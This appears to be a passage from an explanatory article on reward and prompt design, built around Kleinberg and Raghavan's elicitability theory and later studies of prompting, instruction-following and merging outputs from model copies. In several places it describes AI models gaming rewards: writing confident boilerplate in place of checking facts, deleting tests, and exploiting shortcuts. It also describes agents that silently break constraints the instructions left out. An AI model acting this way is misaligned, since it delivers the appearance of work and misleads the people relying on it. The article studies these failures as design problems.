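With both prices at ¼, studying earns the full 1, while cheating and copying earn ¾ each. Because nothing earns more than studying, these prices can serve as the reward. When studying adds only 1 to each mark, the best prices are ⅓ each. Studying then earns ⅔, which matches the earlier figure, but cheating and copying each earn 1.

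With diminishing returns, the designer divides each price by the slope of *f*ᵢ at the wanted plan. If the test mark is rising half as fast as the homework mark at that plan, the test mark's weight has to double. Under the adjusted reward, no small change improves on the wanted plan, and because returns never increase, no large change does either.

### Linear rewards are enough

The same reasoning covers plans that use several actions. The agent may now remove any mix of the actions in use, adding up to one unit, and replace it with any other mix. If every such replacement takes at least one unit, the plan is elicitable. Theorem 3 states that the following are equivalent for any plan that spends the whole budget:

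- Some linear reward elicits it.
- Some monotone reward elicits it.
- Linear rewards can elicit every plan that uses only actions in its support, the set of actions that receive any effort.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable linear reward or shows that none exists. If no linear combination of a set of features works, a more complex formula on the same features will not work either, so the designer would do better to look for another feature.

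It follows directly that whether a plan can be elicited depends only on its support (Corollary 4). If a reward can elicit nine hours of studying and one of revision, some reward can also elicit one hour of studying and nine of revision.

However, an elicitable plan may be only one of several best responses to the reward. Suppose a teacher wants students to spend equal time on reading and writing, and each activity raises its own mark in proportion to effort. If the grade is the sum of the two marks, an equal split is optimal, but so is every other split. Adding the square roots of the marks instead makes the equal split the only best response. A nonlinear reward can therefore determine how students divide their time, even though it never makes a new plan elicitable.

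### Actions that cannot go together

In the original classroom, no grading scheme can make the student both cheat and copy. An hour split evenly between the two adds 1.5 to each mark, but the student can get the same result from 45 minutes of studying. This limit doesn't hurt the teacher, but in other settings the same kind of limit can rule out a combination of actions that the designer wants.

Suppose an AI model writes reports, which the designer scores for apparent accuracy and clarity. Per unit of effort, checking facts adds 3 to the first score, editing the prose adds 3 to the second, and confident boilerplate adds 2 to both. The designer can elicit checking or editing, but not both together, because boilerplate can match their combined effect on the scores with less effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan use this pattern in one of their proofs. They give the replacement effort as ⅔ of a unit,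 which should be ¾, but their conclusion still holds.

Adding an action to a plan can only make the plan harder to elicit, because it gives the agent more mixes of actions to swap out. If a set of actions is elicitable, so is every smaller set within it. It follows (Lemma 10) that a designer who would accept any plan made up of approved actions can elicit one exactly when at least one approved action is elicitable alone. The designer can test this by solving one linear programme per action, though the resulting plan may put all the effort into checking and none into editing.

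### Finding the best elicitable plan

A designer who wants a good mix needs to search among the elicitable plans. Theorem 5 covers the case in which the designer's value for a plan is concave, which roughly means that more of the same brings diminishing returns. If all the approved actions can be elicited together, the designer can easily find the best way to divide the budget among them and then compute a reward that elicits it. If they can't, the designer can check every combination of them, but this is practical only for a short list, since ten actions have 1,023 combinations and thirty have more than a billion.

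In general the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method for every case would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. To prove this, Kleinberg and Raghavan represent each approved action as a point and draw a line between two points if a shortcut like the boilerplate undermines the pair. The elicitable combinations are the sets of points with no line between any two of them, and finding the largest such set is a standard NP-hard problem. This is a worst-case result, so a designer with a few dozen actions and few conflicts may have no trouble.

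Adjusting a reward by trial and error is also difficult because the average of two good rewards can be bad. Scoring the reports only for accuracy leads the agent to check them, and scoring them only for clarity leads it to edit them. Under an equal mix of the two scores, checking and editing each earn 1.5 per unit of effort and boilerplate earns 2, so the agent writes boilerplate. Kleinberg and Raghavan also construct a subtler example, in which two rewards elicit the same two approved actions in different proportions, but their average leads the agent to put effort into an unapproved one.

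### Why larger rewards and budgets do not help

Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change how an agent ranks its plans, so the agent makes the same choice. A student who prefers cheating when the grade is out of 10 will still prefer it when the grade is out of 100.

A larger budget lets the agent do more, but it doesn't make any new support elicitable. Substitutability compares one unit of effort with its replacement, and neither *B* nor *f*ᵢ appears in the calculation. If 40 minutes of cheating and copying can replace an hour of studying, a student with ten hours can make the swap ten times.

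Giving the student more time can, however, make a reward that used to work stop working. Suppose that studying still contributes 2 per hour to each mark, but the test mark is now the natural logarithm of 1 plus the total contribution to it, so it rises more and more slowly. The teacher weights the test mark three times as heavily as the homework mark. A student with one hour spends all of it studying. A student with ten hours studies for two and a half and copies homework for the rest, because more studying would raise the test mark too little. The teacher can still get the student to study for all ten hours, but only by weighting the test mark between 10.5 and 42 times as heavily as the homework mark. A designer who gives a model more computation may likewise have to rebalance the reward.

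Kleinberg and Raghavan note that subtracting a fixed amount from the agent's payoff for each unit of effort is equivalent, in a sense, to giving it a budget of effort. Like a larger budget, a larger reward then leads the agent to work more but doesn't let the designer elicit any new support.

### When effort becomes increasingly costly

The results differ if each further hour on an action is harder for the agent than the last, as in the linear pay model. In that model, a higher pay rate makes the agent work more, and the agent spreads its effort over everything that raises the score.

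Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, show how the cost of effort affects the way an agent divides it among actions. Their agent looks for the lowest-cost way to reach a passing score. The cost of efforts *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on is (*e*₁ᵖ + *e*₂ᵖ + …)^(1/*p*), apart from multipliers that make some actions costlier than others. When *p* is 1, every hour on a given action costs the same, and the agent can minimize its cost by putting all its effort into the action with the most score per unit of cost. When *p* is above 1, effort on each action is proportional to its score per unit of cost raised to the power 1/(*p* − 1).

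Applied to the classroom with equal weights on the two marks, the formula gives these shares of effort for studying:

| *p* | Studying adds 2 to each mark | Studying adds 1 to each mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 90% | 1% |
| 2 | 40% | 25% |
| 3 | 37% | 29% |

When each additional unit of effort on an activity is harder than the last, the teacher always gets some studying but can never get only studying. At *p* = 2, changing the weights doesn't alter the 40%, because any effort that moves away from cheating goes to copying. The sharp line between actions that can and can't be elicited therefore depends on each unit of effort being equally hard. This assumption seems reasonable for some kinds of tampering by AI models, since deleting a test may take a single command. It is less natural for qualities such as clarity, where the first improvements are usually the easiest.

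Efthymiou and colleagues measure how far the agent does only what the principal wants, rather than just whether it does. They treat the efforts as a vector and divide the length of its desirable part by the length of the whole. In the classroom with *p* = 2, this ratio is 0.69 although studying takes only 40% of the hours, so the ratio is not a share of effort. They also find that designing a reward to reach a given ratio is generally a non-convex problem when more than one feature is desirable, so averaging two good designs can again produce a bad one.

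### Rewarding what the principal cannot see

In this extension, features can affect one another, so the principal can encourage unrecorded changes by rewarding their recorded effects. The main example is a doctor who wants patients to reduce their risk of heart disease by eating better, exercising, drinking less and not smoking. Patients often misreport these habits, so the doctor's score uses only diabetes, blood lipids, blood pressure and obesity. A patient can treat those conditions directly, but each habit affects at least three of them.

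Efthymiou and colleagues took the strength of these links from a survey of medical experts, then simulated patients with *p* = 2. These patients put considerable effort into their habits even though the score gave habits no weight. By the same length measure, and with patients who know the score exactly, the desirable part is about 0.85 when the score uses blood pressure alone and 0.78 when it uses blood lipids alone. As in the classroom, an unobserved action attracts effort when it improves several observed features at once.

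The patients shifted their effort towards treatment as they became less sure how the score worked. A better diet affects all four conditions, so when patients are unsure how much each condition counts, the diet's total effect on the score is harder to predict, and treating one condition is less risky. Kleinberg and Raghavan advise against relying on a secret scoring rule, because people work it out from the decisions it produces and insiders gain an unfair advantage. The simulation suggests that secrecy can also discourage the behaviour the principal wants.

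This result may not carry over to AI training. The simulated patients require a given probability of passing, which makes them cautious. When they accept a 50% chance of failure, uncertainty does not affect their choices. It would also not affect the choices of a model trained to maximise an expected linear score.

### What the designer has to know

In the heart disease study, the patients are the ones who are uncertain. Kleinberg and Raghavan's results also require the principal to know every weight αⱼᵢ, which is harder to defend. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, argue that designing a rule to encourage real improvement is as hard as discovering what causes what. On their view, Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that problem is already solved.

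With equal weights on the two marks, studying remains the student's best choice as long as an hour of cheating adds no more than 4 to the test mark. If it adds 5, equal weights fail, but the teacher can still make studying the best choice by giving the test between a third and two fifths of the grade. If it adds more than 6, no weighting works. Similarly, if a model gets better at exploiting the tests faster than it gets better at the task, a reward that was adequate will first need rebalancing and eventually need new features.

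An action missing from the designer's list is worse, because the algorithm checks only swaps among the listed actions. If a student could raise both marks by 3 per hour by stealing the test and homework answers, no grading scheme could make them study, but the original calculation would still give κ = 1.

The theorems do not cover one common remedy, a detector that subtracts points for signs of cheating, because monotone rewards cannot penalise a feature for rising. Suppose that studying adds only 1 to each mark and that a detector registers every hour of cheating or copying. Taking 0.6 off an equally weighted grade for each registered hour leaves those actions with 0.9 and makes studying the best choice. Proving that no monotone reward works therefore does not rule out monitoring.

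### Several agents and repeated work

Theorem 3 also assumes a single agent, or several with identical weights. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) cites a 2020 extension by Alon and colleagues, who found that nonlinear rewards can outperform linear ones when agents differ. Suppose one student gains 5 points per hour from cheating on the test and 3 from copying, while another gains 3 and 5. The test must count for at most 40% of the grade to make the first student study and at least 60% to make the second study, so no linear scheme works for both. Grading on the lower of the two marks does work, if each mark also earns a small credit to keep the reward monotone. For either student, the lower mark is 2 after an hour of studying and 1.875 after an hour of the best mix of cheating and copying.

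Something similar could happen with an AI model that handles many kinds of request. The shortcuts available in a coding task differ from those in an essay, yet a single reward model may score both. Even if each kind of task has a linear combination of features that works for it, there might be no single combination that works for all of them.

The same 2026 paper describes work by Harris and colleagues in which the principal can elicit a wider range of behaviour over repeated rounds, because real improvement carries over from one round to the next while the gains from gaming disappear. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) quantifies the effect in a related model. If the agent gives the next round a weight of δ relative to the present one, and a share γ of any improvement lasts until then, the long-run cost of improving is 1 − δγ times the immediate cost. Improvement is impossible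 to elicit only if this reduced cost exceeds the cost of gaming.

Take the student for whom an hour of studying adds 1 to each mark, and suppose half of what the student learns carries over from each term to the next. Over many terms, the hour adds 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which approaches 2. A student who cares equally about every term will then study under equal weights. Training that scores each output separately doesn't count these later gains. To count them, a designer would have to reward a longer stretch of work, for example by scoring a program after several later changes have been built on it.

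### Agents that choose imperfectly

Kleinberg and Raghavan, like Efthymiou and colleagues, assume that the agent finds its exact best plan given what it knows. Podimata's *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* surveys research on people who adapt to automated decisions. It describes 2021 work by Jagadeesan and colleagues showing that the field's standard methods are brittle when people respond less precisely. One remedy is to design for agents who respond to a slightly noisy version of the rule.

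This gives the teacher a reason to prefer some working schemes over others. If the test counts for 35% of the original grade, an hour of studying earns 2 and an hour of copying earns 1.95, so a small misjudgement is enough to make the student copy. With equal weights, the nearest alternative earns 1.5. Both schemes are equally successful under Theorem 3, but equal weights leave far more room for error.

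An agent's imperfect choices can also help the principal. A student who never thinks of cheating may study even under a scheme that rewards cheating more. Likewise, an AI model may do honest work early in training, before it has found a shortcut, although that work is inelicitable in the formal sense. The theorem describes what the reward will favour once the model finds the shortcut, but not how long that will take.

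## Prompting a language model through broad topics

The teacher in the classroom example has to influence three activities through two marks. A person writing a prompt often has a similar problem, because they name a few broad qualities but care about many narrower ones. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan adapt Kleinberg and Raghavan's model to this case. They mainly study how to combine answers from several copies of a language model, which the next section covers, but they also work out what a designer can get from one copy. Unlike the classroom model, theirs allows for limits on what the agent can produce.

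### Outputs, prompts and limits

Suppose a designer wants a reading list and cares how much of it covers complexity theory (how hard problems are for computers), macroeconomics, and mechanism design (how to set the rules of auctions and markets so that self-interested choices lead to good results). An output can then be written as (*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃), the amount of each topic in that order. Other tasks may have more dimensions, and some of these may be unwanted, such as invented references. No dimension can be negative.

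The prompt mentions only two broad topics, computer science theory and economics, and these are the features. They depend on the output's dimensions as the marks depended on the student's efforts, so αⱼᵢ is now how much a unit of dimension *j* counts towards feature *i*. The prompt implies a monotone reward on the features, and the model picks the best output whose dimensions add up to no more than its computation budget.

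A capability limit is a linear inequality that every output must satisfy. For example, a limit might be that invented references make up at least a twentieth of any reference list a model writes. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan call these limits conic because they restrict an output's proportions but not its size, so doubling an output that meets them gives another that does.

### The test for elicitability

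Take an output that the model can produce and consider a small change to it, *d* = (*d*₁, …, *d*ₘ), where negative entries are reductions. The output is elicitable exactly when no change does all of the following:

- saves budget, so that *d*₁ + … + *d*ₘ < 0
- lowers no feature, so that α₁ᵢ*d*₁ + … + αₘᵢ*d*ₘ ≥ 0 for every feature *i*
- stays within the model's abilities, which means that it does not reduce a dimension already at zero or break a limit that the output only just meets

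If such a change exists, the model can make a small version of it and spend the saved budget on something the prompt rewards, as the student did with a profitable swap. This requires each dimension to appear in at least one output the model can produce. Otherwise, the model might have nothing useful to spend the budget on.

To prove the other direction, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan use Motzkin's transposition theorem, a result about linear inequalities. If no such change exists, the theorem guarantees that the features, the budget and the limits can be weighted so that no small change yields a net gain. The feature weights, adjusted for the slope of each *f*ᵢ as in the classroom example, then serve as a reward that elicits the output. Without capability limits, the test reduces to Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem about advantageous swaps.

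As in the classroom, a larger budget doesn't let the designer elicit any new proportions. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that some reward function works at each budget, but not their further claim that the same one works at every budget. With diminishing returns, the weights may have to change with the budget, as they did for the student with ten hours.

The test also implies that a model of this kind omits any dimension that doesn't affect the prompt's features. Omitting it saves budget without lowering any feature, so the model does so unless a capability limit prevents it.

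### Two broad topics and three narrow ones

Suppose that complexity theory counts fully towards computer science theory, macroeconomics counts fully towards economics, and mechanism design counts partly towards both, with weight *q* for each. If the features are linear, the computer science theory feature is *x*₁ + *qx*₃ and the economics feature is *x*₂ + *qx*₃.

The designer wants a list that is half complexity theory and half macroeconomics, or (½, ½, 0). When *q* is 0.6, the change (−0.6, −0.6, 1) swaps 0.6 units of each wanted topic for one unit of mechanism design. This leaves each feature unchanged and uses 0.2 less of the budget. The even mix therefore fails the test, so no prompt about the two broad topics can elicit it.

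With a budget of 1, an even mix of computer science theory and economics scores 0.5 on each feature, while a list made up entirely of mechanism design scores 0.6 on each. Asking for equal parts of the two fields doesn't help, because the mechanism design list is just as balanced and scores higher.

For other values of *q*, the corresponding swap is (−*q*, −*q*, 1), which changes the total by 1 − 2*q*. This saves budget exactly when *q* is above ½. When *q* is ½ or less, the designer can reward both features equally. A unit of complexity theory or macroeconomics then earns a reward of 1 and a unit of mechanism design earns 2*q*, which is at most 1, so the even mix is a best response. The threshold is therefore ½, and diminishing returns don't change it because the test depends only on the weights α.

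The table applies the test to every combination of the three topics.

| *q* | What some prompt can elicit |
|---|---|
| Below ½ | Complexity theory, macroeconomics or any mix of the two, but no mechanism design |
| Exactly ½ | Any mix of the three |
| Above ½, up to 1 | Any one topic, or mechanism design with one of the others |
| Above 1 | Mechanism design only |

The classroom had the same structure, with *q* = ⅔ when an hour of studying added 2 to each mark and *q* = ⅓ when it added 1.

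The result at exactly ½ is less useful than it looks because the even mix and a list of only mechanism design have identical features, as happens at the classroom's break-even point.

### When a limit on the model helps

Some limits on a model's capabilities make a wanted output easier to elicit. Suppose a prompt asks for a health article that is engaging and authoritative. Anecdotes count fully towards the first quality and jargon towards the second, while good evidence counts only 0.2 towards each. If the model can write anything, it can replace a unit of evidence with 0.2 units of anecdote and 0.2 of jargon. This uses 0.6 fewer units of its budget without lowering either quality, so no prompt of this kind can elicit any evidence.

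Now suppose the model must write at least as much evidence as anecdote and jargon combined, so that *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ *x*₃. With a budget of 2, a prompt that rewards only engagement leads the model to write one unit of anecdote and one of evidence. This scores 1.2 for engagement, compared with 0.4 for two units of evidence. Replacing the evidence with more anecdote would raise the score further, but the constraint prevents it.

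Evidence then makes up exactly half the article, and no single prompt can raise its share, even if the designer wants only evidence. If it made up more than half, the limit would leave some slack, and the model could again swap a little evidence for anecdotes and jargon.

Other limits do harm. Suppose that evidence counts 2 towards each feature, but the model can't write more evidence than anecdotes and jargon combined (*x*₃ ≤ *x*₁ + *x*₂). The model would write only evidence if it could, but this limit forces at least half of the article to be something else.

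A more capable model can therefore be harder to steer with the same prompt. If training removed the limit that made the first model include evidence, the trained model would stop including it in its articles, even though it still could. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan produce a similar interaction in their own experiments but leave the search for broader examples to future work.

### What prompts leave out

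In the formal model, a requirement that affects no feature gets no effort. Real language models are more helpful. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They wrote prompts that each stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements, then checked how often the answers met each requirement, stated or not. Scripts and language models did the checking, and the language models agreed with human judgements 95.6% of the time.

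Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average and by as much as 93.1%. Even so, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. That share was highest for formatting requirements, such as opening with a summary, at 70.7%, and was 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning travellers about bad weather.

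These defaults amount to preferences that the language model applies to every prompt. The formal model does not include them, although some could be described as capability limits that tie an unstated quality to a stated one. Extra computation may also matter in a way the theory rules out. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini met unstated requirements about a fifth more often than Llama 3.3 70B, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it may use some of its computation to work out what the user wants.

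Defaults help less when the missing requirement is specific to the task. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks with part of the instructions missing or vague. When the goal was unclear, task completion fell by 57.2 percentage points, in part because some agents stopped to ask for information. When a constraint was unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points. When the instructions omitted a constraint, every completed run violated it. These violations are close to what the formal model predicts, since the agents did what the instructions rewarded and ignored the rest. They are also more dangerous than a failure to finish, because a finished task gives the user little reason to suspect a problem.

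*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that search for sources and write research reports. Omitting or obscuring a single key detail made many reports cover less of what the user needed, especially when the detail set the scope of the question. Citation accuracy did not change significantly. Omitting the user's preferences usually did less harm.

### Words that mean something else to the model

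A prompt can also fail because the model interprets its words differently from the person who wrote it. In the formal model, the weights α describe how the language model interprets each feature, and the prompt's writer may have other weights in mind. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) develops a method for finding such differences. For each of many descriptive words, the method calculates how the model's internal representation of a prompt without the word would have to change to make the output it gives with the word more likely. Two words that require similar changes have similar effects on the model. The method then searches for pairs that the model treats as similar but that people expect to be unrelated or opposed, counting human judgements only when three annotators agreed.

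They tested the pairs by asking the models to write articles, letters and other pieces with and without the word. Asking Llama 3 8B for an "enthusiastic" piece made the writing more dishonest 97% of the time. One enthusiastic article about the James Webb Space Telescope announced a discovery of water vapour on Mars that might be a sign of life. Asking Mistral 7B for a "witty" piece made the writing more disrespectful 98% of the time.

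The method finds the worst cases rather than typical ones. For Llama 3, the predicted side effect appeared in 79.7% of comparisons on average, but it also appeared in 48.1% when Jones and colleagues picked pairs using the human judgements alone. GPT-4 judged the outputs, and both models tested were small even by 2025 standards.

Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, found side effects in newer models too. They prompted eight models with 13 style words that researchers often use, such as "friendly" and "expert", and compared the answers with neutral ones of similar length. If a word affected only the style it names, answers written with it would beat neutral ones on any other style about half the time. The actual rate differed from 50% by 16.6 percentage points on average. Some of these shifts are welcome, as when a friendly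 answer is also polite, but others are not. For example, in everyday conversation, friendly answers from Llama 3.1 8B beat neutral ones on professionalism only 37.6% of the time.

### Can do, but doesn't

Side effects like these might come from either the prompt or the limits of the model's abilities. To separate the two, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (*What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, 2025) sampled outputs from image and language models and asked people to reproduce them by prompting. The model had already made each target, so its abilities could not be the obstacle. People still did poorly with all the models. They failed to find prompts that worked, but the study does not show that no such prompts existed.

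Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, represented outputs as lists of numbers, much as the formal model does. They asked language models to rewrite texts and measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. A typical request was to change three of these by stated amounts and leave the fourth alone. They compared the requested change with the actual one, and counted any movement at right angles to the request as a side effect. For Llama 3.3 70B, the median ratio of this movement to the total movement was 0.718. The model also made larger errors when asked to make a text harder to read but less formal than when asked to make it harder to read and more formal, probably because difficulty and formality usually go together in real writing.

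More detailed instructions helped the models change the requested qualities by the right amount but did not remove the side effects. Generating several answers and keeping the best one worked better. With four attempts, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B had fewer side effects than Llama 3.3 70B had with one. The smaller model could therefore produce better outputs, but its prompts rarely elicited them.

Chang and colleagues then trained the small model with rewards based on reading difficulty and formality. Each request was to change one and leave the other alone. When the reward covered only the requested change, the average measure of side effects rose from 0.147 to 0.366. A reward that covered both kept it at 0.160 and reduced the overall error from 0.300 to 0.119. This supports the theory's main idea, since the unrequested quality drifted much more when the reward left it out.

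### Writing a more detailed prompt

The designer of the reading list could instead ask for complexity theory and macroeconomics directly. In the formal model, if the prompt has a separate feature for each dimension of the output, every output that the language model can produce is elicitable. This is because a change that lowers no feature lowers no dimension, so it can't save budget. In Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan's experiments, naming the two narrow topics produced lists with 52% of papers on complexity theory, 51% on macroeconomics and none on mechanism design, with some papers counting towards more than one topic.

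The designer doesn't need that much detail. Suppose the prompt asks for complexity theory and economics, and mechanism design counts 0.6 towards economics and nothing towards complexity theory. With equal weights, each wanted topic earns 1 per unit and mechanism design earns 0.6, so the even mix is now elicitable. One narrower word is enough because it removes the only swap that would raise the reward. Telling the model to exclude mechanism design could also work, though this goes beyond the theory, which allows only rewards that rise with their features.

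Adding detail to a prompt can make a language model's output worse, contrary to what the formal model implies. In the formal model, extra features never make an output impossible to elicit, because a reward can ignore them. Yang and colleagues found that language models met 98.7% of requirements when prompts stated them one at a time. When a prompt stated 19 at once, the average fell to 85% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. A few requirements conflicted with each other, but many of those met less often had no obvious conflict.

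Vasileva (2026) measured the decline more precisely in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. The study gave 15 models between 1 and 12 requirements that a program could check, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and used only combinations that passed its compatibility checks. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, met all the requirements less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer.

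Failures on different requirements were nearly independent, so small failure rates add up quickly. A model that meets each requirement 90% of the time will meet seven independent ones together only 48% of the time. Planning the answer first made no difference, and five attempts or a round of self-correction allowed for only one or two more requirements. The limit rises as models improve, since GPT-5.2 had met just two requirements together less than half the time. Checks on letters and word counts are also harder for language models than many ordinary requests, but longer lists of rules cause similar trouble. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes a test of five models in which almost every answer broke at least one rule once there were 80.

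The formal model can't explain these failures because it assumes that the agent always finds the output with the highest reward. An answer that met every requirement would have scored highest, but the language models failed to produce one. A designer who adds a requirement may therefore fix a gap in the reward but make the language model less likely to meet every requirement.

Style words involve a similar trade-off. For each model and type of conversation, Cho and colleagues chose one strong side effect and tried to correct it in the prompt, for example by asking for a friendly but professional answer. On average, this raised the neglected style's win rate against neutral answers by 28.5 percentage points and lowered the requested style's by 13.5. The correction was still worthwhile in most cases, and it weakened the requested style less than any of the three more technical methods they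 tried. Some of the loss may come from the styles themselves, since a human writer would also struggle to be both as warm as possible and fully professional.

To add the right detail, the designer also has to know what is missing. Generating several answers and looking for disagreements often fails to reveal this. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested coding models on deliberately incomplete task descriptions. For between 50.3% and 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark, all ten generated programs behaved the same way. The models had settled on one reading of the task, so comparing their answers would not have shown that there was another.

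People also include instructions for things the model would do anyway. Yang and colleagues found that models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts even when the prompt left them out. They then took prompts with 19 requirements and had a program search for the best subset to state. On Llama 3.3 70B, the resulting prompts were more than 40% shorter, and accuracy across all the requirements, stated or not, rose by 3.8%.

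A shorter prompt relies on the model's defaults, which can change without notice. When developers switched to a newer version of a model, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. For instance, when the prompt didn't ask for answers that were easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce them than the May version.

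## Combining outputs to get what no single prompt elicits

The designer of the reading list wanted half complexity theory and half macroeconomics. In the formal model, no single prompt about computer science theory and economics can elicit that mix, but the designer can get it by asking one copy of the AI model for papers on computer science theory, asking another copy for papers on economics, and joining the two lists. Each copy has only one feature to raise. Mechanism design counts 0.6 towards that feature and the wanted topic counts 1, so neither copy has a reason to include mechanism design.

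Many AI systems work roughly like this, with a lead model sending different instructions to several copies of a model and merging what they return. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan work out when this helps, given that every copy has the same abilities and weaknesses. In their model, copies that receive the same prompt choose the same output, apart from ties, so merging their outputs only helps if the copies are given different rewards.

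### Addition and intersection

Addition multiplies each output by a weight of zero or more and sums the results. Intersection takes the smallest amount in each dimension across the outputs. For the outputs (4, 1, 0) and (2, 3, 1), addition with weights of ½ gives (3, 2, ½) and intersection gives (2, 1, 0).

Addition resembles splitting a job into parts and joining the results. Intersection resembles methods that keep only what several answers agree on, such as some forms of debate between models. The match is looser with real lists, because two lists of ten macroeconomics papers have an intersection of ten in the formal model even if they share no titles.

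A merge expands elicitability if some reward elicits each original output but no combination of reward and budget elicits the merged one. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan identify three mechanisms that can produce this expansion.

### Support expansion

The reading list is their example of support expansion. One copy produces (1, 0, 0), the other produces (0, 1, 0), and adding them with weights of ½ gives (½, ½, 0). A merge expands the support relative to an input if the merged output contains a dimension that the input lacks. This merge expands the support relative to both inputs.

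The designer cannot elicit the even mix because the model can make a swap that gives up some of both wanted topics. A list with only complexity theory has no macroeconomics to give up, so the model cannot make that swap and the designer can still elicit the list. The merge doesn't need a larger budget, because each copy can work with half of it.

### Feasibility expansion and binding set contraction

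The other two mechanisms depend on limits to what the model can produce. The health article from earlier is made up of anecdotes, jargon and evidence, listed here in that order. In one version of the example, evidence counts 2 towards both engagement and authority but can't exceed anecdotes and jargon combined. With a budget of 2, a prompt that rewards only engagement elicits (1, 0, 1), and one that rewards only authority elicits (0, 1, 1). Their intersection is (0, 0, 1), an article made up entirely of evidence. No prompt could elicit this article, because the model can't produce evidence without anecdotes or jargon. This is feasibility expansion, in which the merged output breaks one of the model's limits.

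In the other version, evidence counts only 0.2 towards each feature and must at least equal anecdotes and jargon combined. The same two prompts elicit the same two articles, and their intersection is again (0, 0, 1). This time the model can write an article of pure evidence, but no single prompt elicits it. The limit is binding in both original articles, meaning that they only just meet it, so the model cannot replace their evidence with anecdotes and jargon. The merged article has more evidence than the limit requires. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan use the term binding set contraction for cases like this, where a limit that binds one of the inputs no longer binds the merged output.

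These two merges are wasteful because they use four units of budget to get one unit of evidence, and they depend on both articles containing the same evidence. But giving all four units to a single copy would only make the article longer.

### When merging can help

Theorem 3.7 states that a merge can expand elicitability only if it does at least one of the following:

- It expands feasibility.
- For every input, it either expands the support or contracts the binding set relative to that input.

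To see why, suppose the model can produce a merged output, and neither mechanism in the second condition applies for one of the inputs. The merged output contains nothing that this input lacks, and every limit that binds the input also binds the merged output. The model could therefore make any small change to the input that it could make to the merged output. If a budget-saving swap makes the merged output inelicitable, the same swap makes the input inelicitable, so the designer could not have obtained that input.

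Feasibility expansion is always enough for a merge to help under some set of features, but support expansion is not. Suppose the model has no limits and the designer combines (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) into (1, 1, 1). Each input lacks a dimension that the result contains. If (1, 1, 1) were inelicitable, some swap would save budget without lowering any feature. That swap can't reduce all three dimensions, because this would lower every feature. At least one dimension must therefore stay the same or rise. The model could then make the same swap from the input that lacks that dimension, so that input would be inelicitable too. A designer who can elicit all three pairs can therefore elicit all three dimensions with a single prompt.

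The exact condition closes this gap. It requires that either the merge expands feasibility or the model can make a single budget-saving swap from the merged output that it can't make from any input. The swap must add to at least one dimension, and it must stay impossible from every input even when it is scaled up or down and extra amounts of any dimension are added, as long as the result still saves budget. These variations matter because adding to a dimension never lowers a feature. If the original swap lowers no feature, neither do its variations, so an input that allowed one of them would be inelicitable. In the counterexample, each input rules out some swaps, but no suitable swap is ruled out by all three.

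To prove that the condition is sufficient, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan start from the swap and construct features that it and its variations don't lower, but where any other swap lowers at least one. For the reading list's swap of (−0.6, −0.6, 1), the features are *x*₃, *x*₁ + 0.6*x*₃ and *x*₂ + 0.6*x*₃. The last two are the computer science theory and economics features from the original example.

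Both theorems concern whether there is some set of features for which merging helps. A designer who already has a set of features needs to apply the elicitability test to each input and to the merged output to find out whether merging helps in that case.

### Why intersection needs a limited model

The table shows which mechanisms each kind of merge can use.

| | Feasibility expansion | Support expansion | Binding set contraction |
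|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Addition | No | Yes | Yes |

An intersection can't contain anything that one of its inputs lacks, so it never expands the support. The other two mechanisms require limits on the model, so if the model has none, intersection adds nothing, however vague or precise the prompts are. Kleinberg and Raghavan's results lead to the same conclusion, because every subset of an elicitable set of dimensions is also elicitable. One prompt could therefore have elicited the intersection directly.

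Addition never expands feasibility, because the limits restrict only an output's proportions, and the sum of two outputs that meet a limit also meets it. Addition can still contract the binding set, which is the set of limits an output meets with equality. Suppose a model's limits are *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂ and *x*₁ ≤ ¼*x*₂ + *x*₃. The output (1, 1, 2) meets the first with equality and (2, 4, 1) meets the second with equality, but their sum, (3, 5, 3), is strictly within both. Most importantly, addition can expand the support even when the model has no limits. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan infer that merging can remain useful as models improve, as long as prompts stay coarse.

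The result about intersection applies to a formal agent that always finds its best output. A real language model makes random errors that differ between attempts, so voting among several answers can still help by removing some of them. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalyses data from Choi and colleagues on 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Average accuracy was 67.0% for a single answer, 74.7% for a majority vote over five, and 71.5% for a debate in which five copies read each other's answers.

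### The reference-list experiments

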